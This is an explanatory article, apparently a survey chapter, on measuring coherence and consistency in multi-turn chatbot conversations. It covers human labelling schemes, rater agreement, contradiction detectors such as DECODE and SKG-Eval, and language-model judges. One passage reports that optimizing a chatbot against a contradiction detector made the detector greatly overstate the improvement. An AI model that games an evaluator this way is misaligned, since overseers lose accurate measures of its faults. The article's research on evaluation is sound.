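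Setting the best reply to 0 is also difficult because raters see only two candidates, not every possible reply. Suppose both timetables have five runs, with true advantages of −5 and −6. The comparison shows only that one is a point better. If the developers set the better one to 0, the scores become 0 and −1, and the sum no longer includes the 5 points lost to the contradiction. Knox and colleagues found that learned scores didn't reliably have a maximum of 0. Including examples that continued past the end of the task with no further reward helped by giving the scores a fixed reference point. A rough equivalent in chat would be to compare another reply with ending the conversation, but raters choosing between two replies don't have that option.

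Finally, adding scores across turns works only if they are on the same scale. If raters become less careful as the history grows, their choices will be closer to chance in turn 30 than in turn 3, and the formula will assign a smaller score gap to the same fault. Small errors also accumulate. If a reward model overrates each reply by half a point, the total for a forty-turn conversation will be 20 points too high, enough to offset four contradictions that each lower it by 5 points.

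## Can people judge a whole conversation reliably?

Comparing whole conversations would answer many of the questions that final-reply comparisons leave open, but only if people can do it reliably. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) tested this unusually thoroughly by having people rate the same 400 conversations in four ways and comparing the results.

Students chatted about anything they liked with four chatbots from 2020 and 2021, which are now mainly of historical interest. Each conversation lasted about 30 messages (roughly 15 turns). Finch and colleagues had also tried two other chatbots, which wrote reasonable single replies, but dropped them because they couldn't sustain a conversation. One of these, CEM, was designed to be empathetic. When a student asked what it did for work, it answered "I am sure you will do great!" Students rated its conversations 1.1 out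 of 5 on average.

### Four ways to rate the same conversations

The raters were experienced annotators from the company SurgeHQ who had not taken part in the conversations. In one method, they scored each whole conversation from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including consistency, which meant that the chatbot's replies didn't contradict anything else in the conversation. In a second, they scored every chatbot reply separately on the same scales. In a third, they read two conversations and decided which chatbot did better on each quality.

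The fourth method, ABC-Eval, was new. Raters answered yes or no to whether each chatbot reply showed a particular behaviour. Three of the 16 behaviour labels concern consistency: the chatbot contradicts itself, contradicts or misremembers what the user said, or needlessly repeats information.

Raters had already compared full conversations side by side in ACUTE-Eval, which Margaret Li, Jason Weston and Stephen Roller introduced in 2019. They read two conversations, concentrated on one speaker in each, and answered a question such as which speaker they would rather talk to for a long time. The two conversations don't need a shared history, so researchers can compare chatbots whose conversations went in different directions. Choosing between conversations instead of scoring them also avoids the problem that one rater's 4 may be another's 3. But the questions were about how engaging, interesting,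 human and knowledgeable a speaker seemed, so a contradiction counted only if it affected one of those impressions.

A good method should detect real differences between chatbots. Finch and colleagues compared four chatbots, which make six pairs, and counted how many pairs each method could distinguish at the usual 5% significance level. They used similar amounts of data for each method.

| Method | Measure of consistency | Chatbot pairs told apart (of 6) | Median time for all qualities |
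|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the conversation | Consistency, 1 to 5 | 2 | 2.8 minutes |
| Score for each reply | Consistency, 1 to 5 | 2 | 19.9 minutes |
| Side-by-side choice | Which chatbot is more consistent | 1 | 4.4 minutes per pair |
| Behaviour labels | Contradicts itself | 5 | 15.2 minutes for the final set of labels |
| | Contradicts the user | 1 | |
| | Repeats itself | 3 | |

Across six comparisons, chance alone would produce about 0.3 false differences on average, so it can't explain the five found with the self-contradiction label. All five were also significant at the stricter 1% level. The label for contradicting the user did poorly, possibly because the four chatbots made this mistake about equally often.

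Raters agreed with each other more on most behaviour labels than on most scores or choices. Finch and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On consistency, the SurgeHQ raters reached 0.36 with whole-conversation scores and 0.51 with side-by-side choices, according to *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023). The side-by-side choices had fairly good agreement but told apart only one pair of chatbots, so agreement between raters doesn't guarantee that a method can detect differences.

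The students who chatted with the systems also rated the overall quality of their conversations, and consistency was substantially related to these ratings. Within this and similar groups of qualities, the behaviour labels generally predicted the students' ratings best and the side-by-side choices predicted them worst.

### Why behaviour labels did better

Suppose two raters both notice that the runner's timetable contradicts the advice to run at most three days a week. One gives the conversation 4 out of 5 for consistency because three of its four replies are fine. The other gives it 2 because the one bad reply could hurt the runner. They disagree about how much the contradiction matters, but both would answer yes if asked only whether the fourth reply contradicts an earlier one.

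Labelling each reply also makes raters look for rare faults. Contradictions and needless repetition appeared in about 5% of the chatbots' replies, so a rater forming a general impression of 15 replies could easily miss the only bad one. Scoring each reply from 1 to 5 takes as much reading but leaves raters to decide how severe a fault is, and it distinguished no more chatbots than a single score for the conversation. Whole-conversation scores for different qualities also overlapped a good deal, as they would if raters who disliked a conversation marked it down on everything.

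The labels needed several rounds of testing. In the first, raters had to track four to nine labels at a time, which they complained was too much to remember, and alpha was only 0.18. Finch and colleagues then split the work into smaller tasks with one to four related labels each. Among raters with graduate-level education, alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.50, although the conversations were also different.

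They also trained the raters, who each labelled three practice conversations per task and saw an explanation of every mistake. To qualify for the consistency task, a rater had to make mistakes on fewer than three replies in the last practice conversation. Because this training was part of the behaviour-label procedure, the experiment can't show how much of the advantage came from the labels themselves.

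The advantage didn't extend to every quality. For relevance, which is close to local coherence, reply-by-reply scores distinguished three pairs of chatbots, while whole-conversation scores, the label for irrelevant replies and the label for ignoring the user each distinguished two. This makes sense if relevance is more a matter of degree, whereas a contradiction is usually either present or absent. None of the labels covered global coherence, so a conversation could drift away from the user's purpose without any reply getting a bad mark.

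### Who should do the rating?

In their second study, Finch and colleagues compared ratings of these conversations from four groups: the 46 students who had chatted with the systems, eight students who only read the transcripts, 32 SurgeHQ raters and three chatbot developers. Agreement between groups was generally low. For consistency, alpha between the students who had chatted and the SurgeHQ raters was 0.20 with scores. When they chose which of two chatbots was more consistent, alpha was 0.01, about the level expected by chance.

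People can disagree about single conversations and still reach the same overall judgment of the chatbots, so the study also compared how large a difference each group found between the chatbots. When scoring conversations, the groups found similar differences, except that the developers tended to find larger ones. The results of side-by-side choices varied more between groups. The developers agreed closely with each other on consistency (alpha = 0.82 for side-by-side choices), but only 11 pairs of conversations had ratings from two developers.

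The outside students and the SurgeHQ raters had the most similar results on consistency. Finch and colleagues suggest that people who weren't in the conversation judge objective qualities like this better because they are less emotionally involved. Outside readers can also scroll back to check what the chatbot said, while a user who has just finished chatting may rely on memory. The user is still the better judge of whether the conversation was satisfying.

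However, outside raters are harder to recruit. Students were far less willing to read other people's conversations than to chat with a bot themselves, and many workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk, failed the training.

### Agreement on newer conversations

Recent studies of conversations with large language models report very different levels of agreement. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, August 2026) compares 175 pairs of hotel and restaurant conversations. A language model played a customer with a particular personality, and the two assistants in each pair had different instructions about adapting to that personality. Two people judged which assistant the customer would find more satisfying, or whether the two were about the same. They gave the same answer 47.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.189.

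The formula for kappa is

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

With three possible answers, these raters would have agreed about 35% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.474 − 0.351) / (1 − 0.351), or about 0.19. Raters called 22% of the pairs "about the same". When Shoaeinaeini and colleagues left out those answers, agreement rose to 65.1% and kappa to 0.304.

*HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, reports 79.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.673. Its raters read the beginning of a conversation with someone in distress and chose the better of two short messages to continue it. Both messages replied to the same history, as in a final-reply comparison.

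It's tempting to conclude that people can judge replies but not conversations. However, the two studies differ in too many other ways:

- The HEART raters chose the more natural and empathetic message, while the others had to guess how satisfied a customer with a particular personality would be.
- HEART included messages of very uneven quality. The original ones from its source dataset won only about 11% of their comparisons (as judged by language models), so many choices were probably easy. In the booking study, both conversations in a pair came from the same model, and only its instructions differed.
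- HEART's description of its method says that ties were not allowed, but its results include 17.4% ties in comparisons between human and model messages. If its two agreement figures describe the same ratings, chance agreement was about 37%, which suggests that ties counted as a third answer.

To find out how much harder whole conversations are to judge, researchers would need the same raters to answer the same question about the same systems, once with a shared history and once with two separate conversations.

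### Judging one criterion at a time

Raters in the booking study had to weigh helpfulness, tone, clarity and several other things in a single choice. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) gave raters a narrower task. PADMÉ is a method for generating pairs of conversations to test model judges. A language model writes instructions that make a customer-service assistant bad, adequate or good on one criterion, such as friendliness, and the assistant told to do better on that criterion should win. To check these intended winners, six people compared 150 pairs without seeing the instructions. They had to judge only the named criterion, even if the friendlier assistant failed to solve the customer's problem.

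On average, two raters agreed on 67.6% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.35. This is only slightly higher than in the booking study without ties, so naming a criterion isn't enough to make a comparison reliable. Agreement also varied widely depending on the two raters, from 56.0% to 81.3%. The raters worked in groups of three, and all three agreed on 51% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random.

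Some criteria were much easier to judge than others. The majority picked the intended winner in 90% of the friendliness pairs, 68% of those about solving the customer's problem and 62% of those about clear communication. A reader can notice friendliness in almost any message, but has to follow the whole exchange to know whether the problem was solved. The instructions may also have changed the assistant's friendliness more than its clarity. Coherence and consistency were not among the criteria, but they are probably closer to the harder ones because judging them requires relating distant parts of a conversation.

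Raters also said how sure they were. Agreement (alpha) was 0.545 for the 41 pairs on which all three raters felt certain and 0.270 for the rest. Confidence ratings are easy to collect and give a rough idea of which judgements to trust. Short reading times may also have limited agreement. Chang and colleagues told raters that about a minute per pair should be enough, although the typical conversation had 18 to 48 messages, depending on the subject.

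People rank systems more reliably than they judge individual conversations. In *F-Actor* (Züfle, Klejch and colleagues, 2026), 12 researchers scored dialogues from 1 to 5 on coherence and on how well they followed a short written story. The dialogues came from two versions of a speech model and from the dataset used to train it. Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters put everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. It was 0.517 for individual dialogues but 1.00 for the three sources, which means every rater ranked the sources in the same order.

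Averaging over many conversations cancels out random disagreements between raters, which is enough for deciding which model to release. Preference training uses labels for individual conversations. A large dataset can also average out random errors in those labels, but it can't correct a mistake that most raters make, such as overlooking a contradiction with something said 20 messages earlier.

### What it costs

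In Züfle and colleagues' study, researchers took an average of 56.1 minutes to give 60 dialogues one score each, or just under a minute per dialogue. SurgeHQ's raters took 2.8 minutes to give a conversation eight scores. The final set of behaviour labels took more than five times as long, but a developer interested in only a few behaviours can collect just those labels. Finch and colleagues paid $0.87 per conversation for the three consistency labels and $1.87 for four labels about relevance and changes of topic. At their target wage of $20 an hour, that is about 2.6 and 5.6 minutes of work.

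Longer conversations could take disproportionately more work to check for contradictions. A rater who compared every pair of replies would make 105 comparisons for 15 replies and 1,225 for 50, nearly 12 times as many for a conversation just over three times as long. People rely on memory instead, which is probably why they miss contradictions.

### A design for coherence and consistency

These findings suggest measuring consistency by labelling specific faults and coherence by scoring the whole conversation, with the two tasks kept separate. The procedure below combines methods that worked in these studies with a few untested additions.

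1. Hire outside readers, and train them on three practice conversations per task with an explanation of each mistake. Admit only those who do well on the last one.
2. For consistency, have the rater keep a list of the assistant's claims and advice, the user's facts and instructions, and any role the assistant has taken on. This is a simple commitment store, and it saves the rater from searching the entire history at every reply.
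3. At each reply, ask whether the assistant contradicts itself, contradicts the user's facts, drops an instruction or abandons its role. Four labels is the most that any task in the final version of ABC-Eval contained. For every "yes", the rater must quote the earlier passage.
4. Have two people do this independently, and show every fault that either of them marks to a third person, along with the two quoted passages. The third person decides whether the conflict is a real fault or a legitimate revision.
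5. For coherence, give different raters one sentence stating what the user wanted, including any later change of purpose. Ask them to score from 1 to 5 how well the conversation served that purpose, say how confident they are, and mark the point where it first went off course.
6. If the goal is a preference between two conversations, compare them separately on consistency and coherence. Allow ties, and keep both results instead of merging them into one overall choice.

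The third person matters because raters overlook faults. Suppose each of two raters notices a given contradiction 60% of the time, independently of the other. Both will mark it in only 36% of cases, but at least one will in 84%. Keeping only the faults both marked would therefore discard most of the real ones. The third person can check a marked contradiction with little reading, because a rater has already found the two passages.

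At the rates Finch and colleagues paid, two raters would cost about $5.50 for a 30-message conversation, or $11 for a pair. Ten thousand pairs would cost about $110,000, plus the third person's time. The price could be higher because keeping a list and quoting passages take extra time.

Agreement between raters can't show on its own whether the procedure works, since two raters who miss the same contradiction still agree. Developers should therefore insert known contradictions into some conversations, at different distances from the statements they contradict, and measure how many the raters find. They should also insert some properly announced corrections, to check that raters don't mark these as faults.

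## How can software detect contradictions and drift across turns?

Trained people need several minutes to check one conversation, which is too slow for a chatbot with millions of users. Attempts to automate the work began with a task called natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns one of three labels. If the premise is "I run three days a week", the hypothesis "I run every week" is an entailment, because it must be true if the premise is. "I run five days a week" is a contradiction, and "I own a bicycle" is neutral.

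### Comparing pairs of sentences

*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) applied this task to chatbots. It used chats in which each person plays a character described in a few sentences. Crowdworkers summarized each of the 10,832 descriptive sentences as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (I, have pet, dog). Software matched the triples to lines in the chats, then labelled pairs of sentences by comparing their triples. Two sentences with the same triple count as an entailment. A changed relation, object or number can make a contradiction, as with "I have a brother and 3 sisters" and "I have a brother and four sisters". This produced about 310,000 training pairs without anyone judging each pair.

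One model labelled 86% of the test pairs correctly after this training, compared with 46% after training on image captions. Welleck and colleagues then used a similar model to penalize candidate replies that contradicted the character's description. On test cases about things a character has, the share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the description fell from 32.5% to 9.0%.

They counted as a contradiction any two statements that the same person is unlikely to make, such as "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor", although some people are both. They also assumed that every contradiction lies within a single pair of sentences. This simplification is reasonable for a short character description, but a long conversation can be inconsistent in many more ways.

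### DECODE

Nie and colleagues extended the task to anything said earlier in a conversation and called it DECODE (dialogue contradiction detection). Crowdworkers read the start of an existing dialogue, continued it so that the last utterance contradicted an earlier one, and marked the earlier utterances involved. They wrote 17,713 contradictory dialogues, at most 20 per person, which kept the examples varied. Three other people checked some of the dialogues, and the test set includes only those that all three found contradictory, about 65% of those checked. The contradictions in the test set are therefore clearer than many that a detector would meet in use.

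The best detector uses RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that researchers can adapt to classify text. It works in three steps:

1. Collect everything the last speaker said earlier in the dialogue.
2. Pair each of these utterances with the last one, and estimate the probability that the two conflict.
3. Take the highest probability, and report a contradiction if it is above 0.5.

Suppose the runner's timetable gets contradiction probabilities of 0.03, 0.91 and 0.02 when paired with the assistant's three earlier replies. The maximum is 0.91, so the detector reports a contradiction and can point to the second reply as evidence. Averaging could miss the contradiction, because the two harmless pairs lower the score to 0.32.

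Nie and colleagues compared this method with giving the same kind of model the whole history at once.

| Test set | Accuracy with pairs | Accuracy with the whole history |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions written by crowdworkers | 93.2% | 96.9% |
| 764 dialogues between people and chatbots | 84.7% | 70.0% |
| Dialogues with the contradicted statement removed | 78.4% | 34.4% |

The version that read the whole history did best on the written test, but it also reported a contradiction in about two thirds of the dialogues from which the researchers had removed the contradiction. It had apparently learned to recognize the style of deliberately contradictory sentences. The version that read statements in pairs had to compare them, and it worked much better on real chatbots.

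Even so, the 84.7% figure makes the detector look more reliable than it is, because half of the 764 dialogues end in a contradiction. In the original conversations, only 381 of the 8,933 chatbot replies (4.3%) were contradictory. On that full set, the detector found 74% of the contradictions, but only 24% of the replies it flagged were contradictory, which implies about 283 correct detections and 900 false alarms. If half of the replies had been contradictory, about 88% of the same detector's flags would have been correct. Contradictions may be even rarer in ordinary use, because the researchers had asked some of the people to goad the chatbots into contradicting themselves.

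Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, tested the released DECODE detector on 1,634 replies from the ABC-Eval conversations, which human raters had already labelled. Its F1 score for self-contradiction was 31.1 out of 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged replies that are real contradictions) and recall (the share of real contradictions found). When the researchers scored one set of human labels against another, F1 was only 44.3, so no detector could have come close to 100. The test was also somewhat unfair to DECODE because one of the four chatbots had used it to choose replies, which probably removed many of the contradictions it could recognize.

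The detector is more useful for comparing chatbots than for judging single replies. Its average score for each chatbot correlated at 0.81 with the rate of contradictions that people found. But these comparisons could become less reliable once developers optimize a chatbot against the detector. Nie and colleagues had a chatbot generate 40 candidate replies and used the detector to avoid contradictory ones. This reduced contradictions, but the detector greatly overstated the improvement. The share of chosen replies that it flagged fell from 29.0% to 1.1%, while the share that people found contradictory fell only from 31.8% to 25.6%.

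### What pairing misses

The detector compares a speaker's words only with that speaker's own earlier words, so it misses cases where the assistant contradicts the user, for example by telling the runner that she has never been injured. It can also miss a conflict between two of the assistant's own statements when one of them depends on the user's words. If she asks "Should I run every day?" and the assistant answers "No", the detector processes the "No" without her question and is unlikely to flag a conflict with a later plan for daily runs.

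Comparing pairs also misses conflicts that appear only when three statements are combined, and conflicts within a single reply. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes CDConv, a Chinese benchmark with three types of contradiction, one of which occurs within a sentence.

The detector can wrongly flag a justified change in advice as a contradiction. If the runner tells the assistant that her physiotherapist has cleared her for five days a week, and the assistant updates its advice, the detector compares the new advice with the old without taking her message into account.

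Longer conversations also make false alarms more likely, because the detector takes the maximum over more pairs. Suppose each harmless pair independently has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 5% with five earlier replies and about 39% with fifty. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more real contradictions.

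### Learning coherence from damaged conversations

Coherence has no equivalent of a contradictory pair, so researchers trained models to tell real conversations from damaged ones. In *DynaEval*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) damaged conversations by either replacing one utterance with a random one from another conversation or shuffling one speaker's utterances and leaving the other's in place. Their model represents a conversation as a network of utterances, with links that record who spoke and in what order. It learns to score the original higher than the damaged copy. It picked the original in 85% to 99% of cases, depending on the dataset and the kind of damage.

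The model was less successful at matching human judgements. On 124 conversations, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 with people's ratings of coherence and 0.35 with their ratings of consistency.

One reason is that current chatbots rarely make the mistakes these models learn to find. Shuffling the runner's conversation might put the timetable before her request for one, whereas a real chatbot gives it to her at the right moment and in good English, but schedules two runs too many. The artificial contradictions in *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment* (2019) included even cruder examples, such as ungrammatical strings of words chosen at random from the conversation. By contrast, *RankJudge* (2026) specifies contradictions as slight as calling something "one of several factors" after calling it the "primary factor".

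Ghazarian, Wen and colleagues (*DEAM*, 2022) tried to damage conversations more realistically by changing their meaning instead of their word order. Their software converts each conversation into a graph of who did what to whom. It then inserts a negated or opposite version of an earlier statement, swaps pronouns, replaces a concept with another from the same conversation, or deletes questions and details, and turns the graph back into fluent text.

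To isolate the effect of the damage, they trained the same kind of classifier on each type. On nearly the same set of rated conversations, the correlation with human coherence ratings was 0.47 for DEAM's changes and 0.32 for DynaEval's. On 2,200 conversations with other chatbots, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.14. More realistic damage therefore helped, but the scores still poorly predicted how coherent people would find a conversation in the larger set.

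DEAM's classifier may also have learned to spot traces of the conversion to a graph and back, rather than incoherence. The conversion tends to lose details such as verb tense, and only the damaged conversations went through it. Putting the coherent conversations through the same conversion, without changing their meaning, would remove that clue.

### SKG-Eval

Software can keep an explicit record of what the assistant has said, instead of learning from examples of bad conversations. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) builds such a record, which resembles Hamblin's commitment store. At each turn, a language model extracts claims as triples, such as (skipping breakfast, slows, metabolism). The software adds them to a graph in which subjects and objects are points and relations are the lines between them. It merges a new subject with an existing one when their names are similar enough in meaning,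 so the same subject doesn't appear under two names.

Fixed rules then compare each new claim with each older claim about the same thing. The first rule that applies to a pair sets the confidence that the two claims conflict.

| What the rule looks for | Example | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A negation in only one claim | Reading fiction every night, then not reading fiction | 0.95 |
| Opposite relations | Watering increases soil moisture, then decreases it | 0.88 |
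| Different numbers | Owning 3 dogs, then 1 | 0.92 |
| Two values where only one is possible | Two different birthplaces | At least 0.60 |
| Similar relations with somewhat different objects | A favourite colour of blue, then green | At least 0.45 |

The logic score is 1 minus the highest confidence found. The software also scores the turn's relevance to the user's question and its connection to the earlier conversation. In ordinary dialogue, the turn's score is 50% relevance, 20% connection and 30% logic. A turn passes at 0.60, but if its logic score is below 0.60, the software caps the total at 0.40.

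Shil and Samui illustrate this with a conversation about breakfast. The last column below follows from the component scores they give.

| Turn | New claim | Relevance | Connection | Logic | Score before any cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skipping breakfast slows metabolism | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.940 |
| 2 | Skipping breakfast triggers a "conservation mode" | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.904 |
| 3 | Carbohydrates are the preferred fuel source | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.705 |
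| 4 | Skipping breakfast has no effect on metabolic rate | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.615 |

In turn 4, the word "no" triggers the negation rule, so the logic score is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. The total is

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.615

The cap reduces the score for a direct contradiction to 0.40. Without it, the contradiction would pass because the reply is relevant and on topic. The software also reports which two claims conflict and which rule found them, so a person can check the result quickly.

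The session score combines an average of the turn scores, weighted towards recent turns, with a term for the trend:

session score = weighted average + 5 × (number of turns / 20) × slope

The slope is the average change in score from one turn to the next. For the breakfast conversation, with turn 3 at 0.705 and turn 4 at 0.40, the weighted average is about 0.71 and the slope is about −0.19. With four turns, the multiplier is 1, so the session score is about 0.53. If the failed turn had come second and the others had kept their order, the score would have been about 0.72. Penalizing a later failure more makes sense for measuring whether a conversation is getting worse, but not for measuring how much harm a contradiction does, because bad advice in the second turn can mislead the user for the rest of the conversation.

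### Problems with the rules

The breakfast example doesn't follow the system's own rules. The logic score in turn 3 is 0.55, below the cutoff of 0.60, so the software should cap the turn's score at 0.40, but Shil and Samui say the turn passes. By their definitions, the rules should not have found a conflict at all, because they compare only claims that share a subject or object, and both "carbohydrates" and "fuel source" were new to the conversation.

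The lowest confidence that any rule can assign is 0.45, which gives a logic score of 0.55. This is below the 0.60 cutoff, so every reported conflict makes the turn fail, however doubtful the conflict is. Shil and Samui set these thresholds by hand and kept them fixed across their tests. That avoids tuning them to each benchmark, but it gives no evidence that 0.60 is the right cutoff.

The rules also handle corrections badly. They exempt changes that the user requests with words such as "change", "replace" or "instead". If the runner writes "My physiotherapist has cleared me for five days a week", she uses none of these words, and the assistant could lose points for updating its advice. *Towards Proactive Detection* notes a related difficulty: users' messages can conflict with their earlier requirements without any explicit sign of revision. The rules don't exempt an assistant's corrections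 of its own mistakes. Suppose it says in a fifth turn that skipping breakfast does slow metabolism after all. The software removes a turn's claims from later comparisons only if the turn scored below 0.40, and turn 4 scored exactly 0.40, so the correction would conflict with the mistake and fail as well.

The software would probably miss the contradiction in the runner's timetable. The timetable lists runs from Monday to Friday without mentioning the number five, and the extraction prompt tells the model not to infer anything the text doesn't state, so the number rule would have nothing to compare with "three". As written, that rule also doesn't check whether two numbers measure the same thing, so it could report a conflict between running three times a week and running five kilometres.

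Gradual drift is hard to detect for a different reason. A new item gets full marks for connection if a claim links it to anything mentioned earlier. In the digression from shoes to soles, rubber and plantations, each item is linked to the one before, so the connection score could stay at its maximum while the conversation moves further from the runner's purpose. The relevance score might fall, but only if the replies also stopped matching her questions.

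### How well does SKG-Eval compare with model judges?

Shil and Samui compared SKG-Eval with a GPT-4o judge that sees the full history. On MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations, the rank correlation with human ratings of whole sessions was 0.74 for SKG-Eval and 0.61 for GPT-4o. SKG-Eval's correlation fell to 0.65 when they replaced its contradiction rules with an NLI model, which suggests that the rules helped. Scoring 1,000 turns cost $0.71 with SKG-Eval and $27.10 with GPT-4o.

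However, some of the difference between the two methods may come from GPT-4o's prompt, which told it to rate only the latest reply, with a single number from 1 to 5 and no explanation. The human raters considered relevance, historical consistency, logical coherence, the severity of contradictions and usefulness. SKG-Eval measures exactly the first three. A newer judge with the raters' instructions would be a fairer comparison.

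The test of individual rules is weaker evidence. SKG-Eval reached an average F1 of 79.8 on it, against 60.4 for GPT-4o, but the test consists of six sessions that Shil and Samui designed around their own rules. Five contain a supposed conflict, and the sixth contains a user's revision. One supposed conflict is between washing dirty dishes and sweeping the kitchen floor, but the same person can easily do both, so a judge that correctly finds no contradiction there would lose points.

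They also had six chatbots hold these conversations, and SKG-Eval ranked the chatbots in the same order as people did. The GPT-4o judge agreed less with people. The paper reports a Kendall's tau of 0.73 for it, but the scores listed in the paper give 0.33. SKG-Eval's exact match with people's ranking depends on very small differences, since the third and fourth chatbots scored 0.742 and 0.741.

*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system, designed mainly to check replies against reference documents. The researchers also tested it on 500 dialogues, half of which contained a contradiction written by a model. This experiment showed that a record of claims can be incomplete.

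| What the model could use to check for contradictions | F1 with GPT-5 | F1 with DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted claims only | 24.9 | 34.6 |
| Full conversation and earlier claims | 86.1 | 72.7 |
| Full conversation without earlier claims | 85.1 | 50.0 |
| Full conversation, one overall judgement | 89.1 | 65.0 |

Extracting claims from a conversation can lose context needed to detect a contradiction. For example, "the assistant's brother lives out of town" and a later claim that "the assistant's brother lives in the city" are compatible if there are two brothers, but the conversation makes clear that there is only one. SKG-Eval's rules also work from extracted claims, so they can lack the same kind of context. A list of claims can still help a weaker model find the relevant passage, as DeepSeek-V3's results show, though GPT-5 did almost as well without one.

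These scores come from a balanced test, as did DECODE's high accuracy. If GPT-5, given both the conversation and the claims, kept the same error rates when only 4.3% of replies were contradictory, about one flag in five would be correct. A person would still have to review the flags, though comparing two quoted claims takes far less time than rereading the conversation.

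## How well do language models judge whole conversations?

The simplest way to automate the judging of conversations is to give a language model a whole transcript to score, or two transcripts to choose between. A current model can read a long conversation in seconds and needs no list of claims or hand-written rules. But its judgment depends on the question it is asked, and researchers who ask models to judge "coherence" mean quite different things by the word.

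### Three meanings of coherence

In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) steered assistants towards particular values, such as security or independence, during ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. A judge then rated the coherence of each reply from 0 to 100. It could see the earlier conversation, but its instructions were to score the latest reply and to "Judge ONLY the form, NOT the content." It looked for good grammar, fluent language and clear connections between sentences, and was not supposed to penalize a reply for being wrong or unhelpful.

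This definition suited one purpose of the study, which was detecting when steering made a model's text break down. Some steering methods alter a model's internal activity directly, which can cause repetitive loops, and in the worst cases the average coherence score fell from about 93 to below 30. But the score did not reflect changes in what an assistant favoured. When Llama-3.1-8B was instructed to favour power over concern for others, it did so for a few turns but favoured concern for others by turn 7, according to a probe that estimates values from the model's internal activity. Its coherence score still averaged 92.7, almost the same as without steering (93.0).

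*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) asked judges to consider logical flow, clear structure, consistent argument, organization and readability. The judges saw a single question and its answer, so there was no earlier conversation for the answer to contradict.

*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) comes closest to the linguists' meaning of coherence. In this benchmark, coding agents (language models that can edit and run software) fix 500 real programming problems by talking to a simulated user. The judge reads the whole dialogue and checks whether each of the agent's turns follows from the messages before it, and whether the turns together lead towards a solution. A dialogue gets 3 points if it meets both criteria, 2 if it meets one and 1 if it meets neither.

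| Study | What the judge scores | What "coherence" covers | What the judge could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liscio and colleagues | The latest reply, with the history as context | Grammar, fluency, links between sentences | A fluent change of advice or values |
| Wang and colleagues | One answer, without a history | Structure, argument, readability | Any conflict with an earlier turn |
| King and Flanigan | The whole dialogue | Each turn follows, and the whole serves the user's purpose | A contradiction in a reply that is otherwise on task |

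The runner's timetable would probably score well under all three definitions because it is tidy, answers her request, and moves the conversation towards a training plan. The first prompt mentions "internal consistency", which a judge might apply to the earlier advice, but the ban on judging content makes that less likely. A high coherence score is therefore weak evidence of consistency unless the judge is explicitly asked to check for contradictions with earlier turns.

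### Agreement with people

King and Flanigan checked their judge, Gemma 4 31B, against human ratings of 360 dialogues, 30 from each of 12 systems. The systems paired each of four language models with each of three agent designs. Agreement was moderate for coherence (kappa = 0.51) and higher for naturalness, or how easy the agent was to understand and talk to (kappa = 0.70). This version of kappa counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement.

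They also tested whether the judge ranked systems in the same order as people did. People's coherence ratings differed significantly between the two systems in 51 pairs, and the judge put 43 of these pairs (84.3%) in the same order. For naturalness, it matched people on all 42 such pairs. Chance could explain some of the eight reversals, since people rated only 30 dialogues per system, but the judge's scores may also depend on features of a dialogue that don't affect people's ratings.

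Naturalness is probably easier to judge because many of its faults are visible in a single message. GPT-5, for example, sometimes showed users parts of its internal instructions. To judge coherence, a reader has to follow the whole dialogue, and people find that hard too. When SurgeHQ raters scored entire conversations for consistency, their agreement was only 0.36, although that figure comes from different conversations and a different statistic. The judge's 0.51 may therefore be close to what a second person would achieve.

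Model judges were much weaker a few years ago. In 2023, Finch and colleagues used ChatGPT-3.5 to check individual replies in the ABC-Eval conversations for particular faults. Its F1 score for self-contradiction was 20.7, lower than the DECODE detector's 31.1. It flagged 250 replies as self-contradictory, about two and a half times as many as people did, and still missed obvious cases. In one conversation, a chatbot said it had never heard of a singer and then praised the distinctive sound of her album. ChatGPT did not flag this as a contradiction, on the grounds that the chatbot was "simply expressing" an opinion.

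Finch and colleagues also examined ChatGPT's explanations where it disagreed with people, covering all nine behaviours they tested. About 14% of the errors they recorded involved forgetting something said earlier, and 4% involved confusing the two speakers. ChatGPT's labels cost only two cents per conversation for each behaviour, compared with $0.29 to $1.96 for human labels. When the researchers asked it to label every reply in a conversation at once, it often focused on only some of them, so they asked about one reply at a time. ChatGPT-3.5 is long out of date, but this approach may still be useful with newer models.

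### Hiding one flaw in one turn

Human ratings are an imperfect standard for judges because people also miss contradictions. *RankJudge*, a benchmark from Layer 6 AI and the University of Toronto, instead uses pairs of conversations with a flaw that the researchers know in advance. They create each pair as follows:

1. Software picks a document (a machine-learning paper, a biomedical text or a company's annual report), a type of user and one of seven flaws.
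2. GPT-5.5 plans and writes a conversation about the document with the flaw in exactly one of the assistant's replies. That reply should match the others in tone and length, so that someone skimming the text notices nothing.
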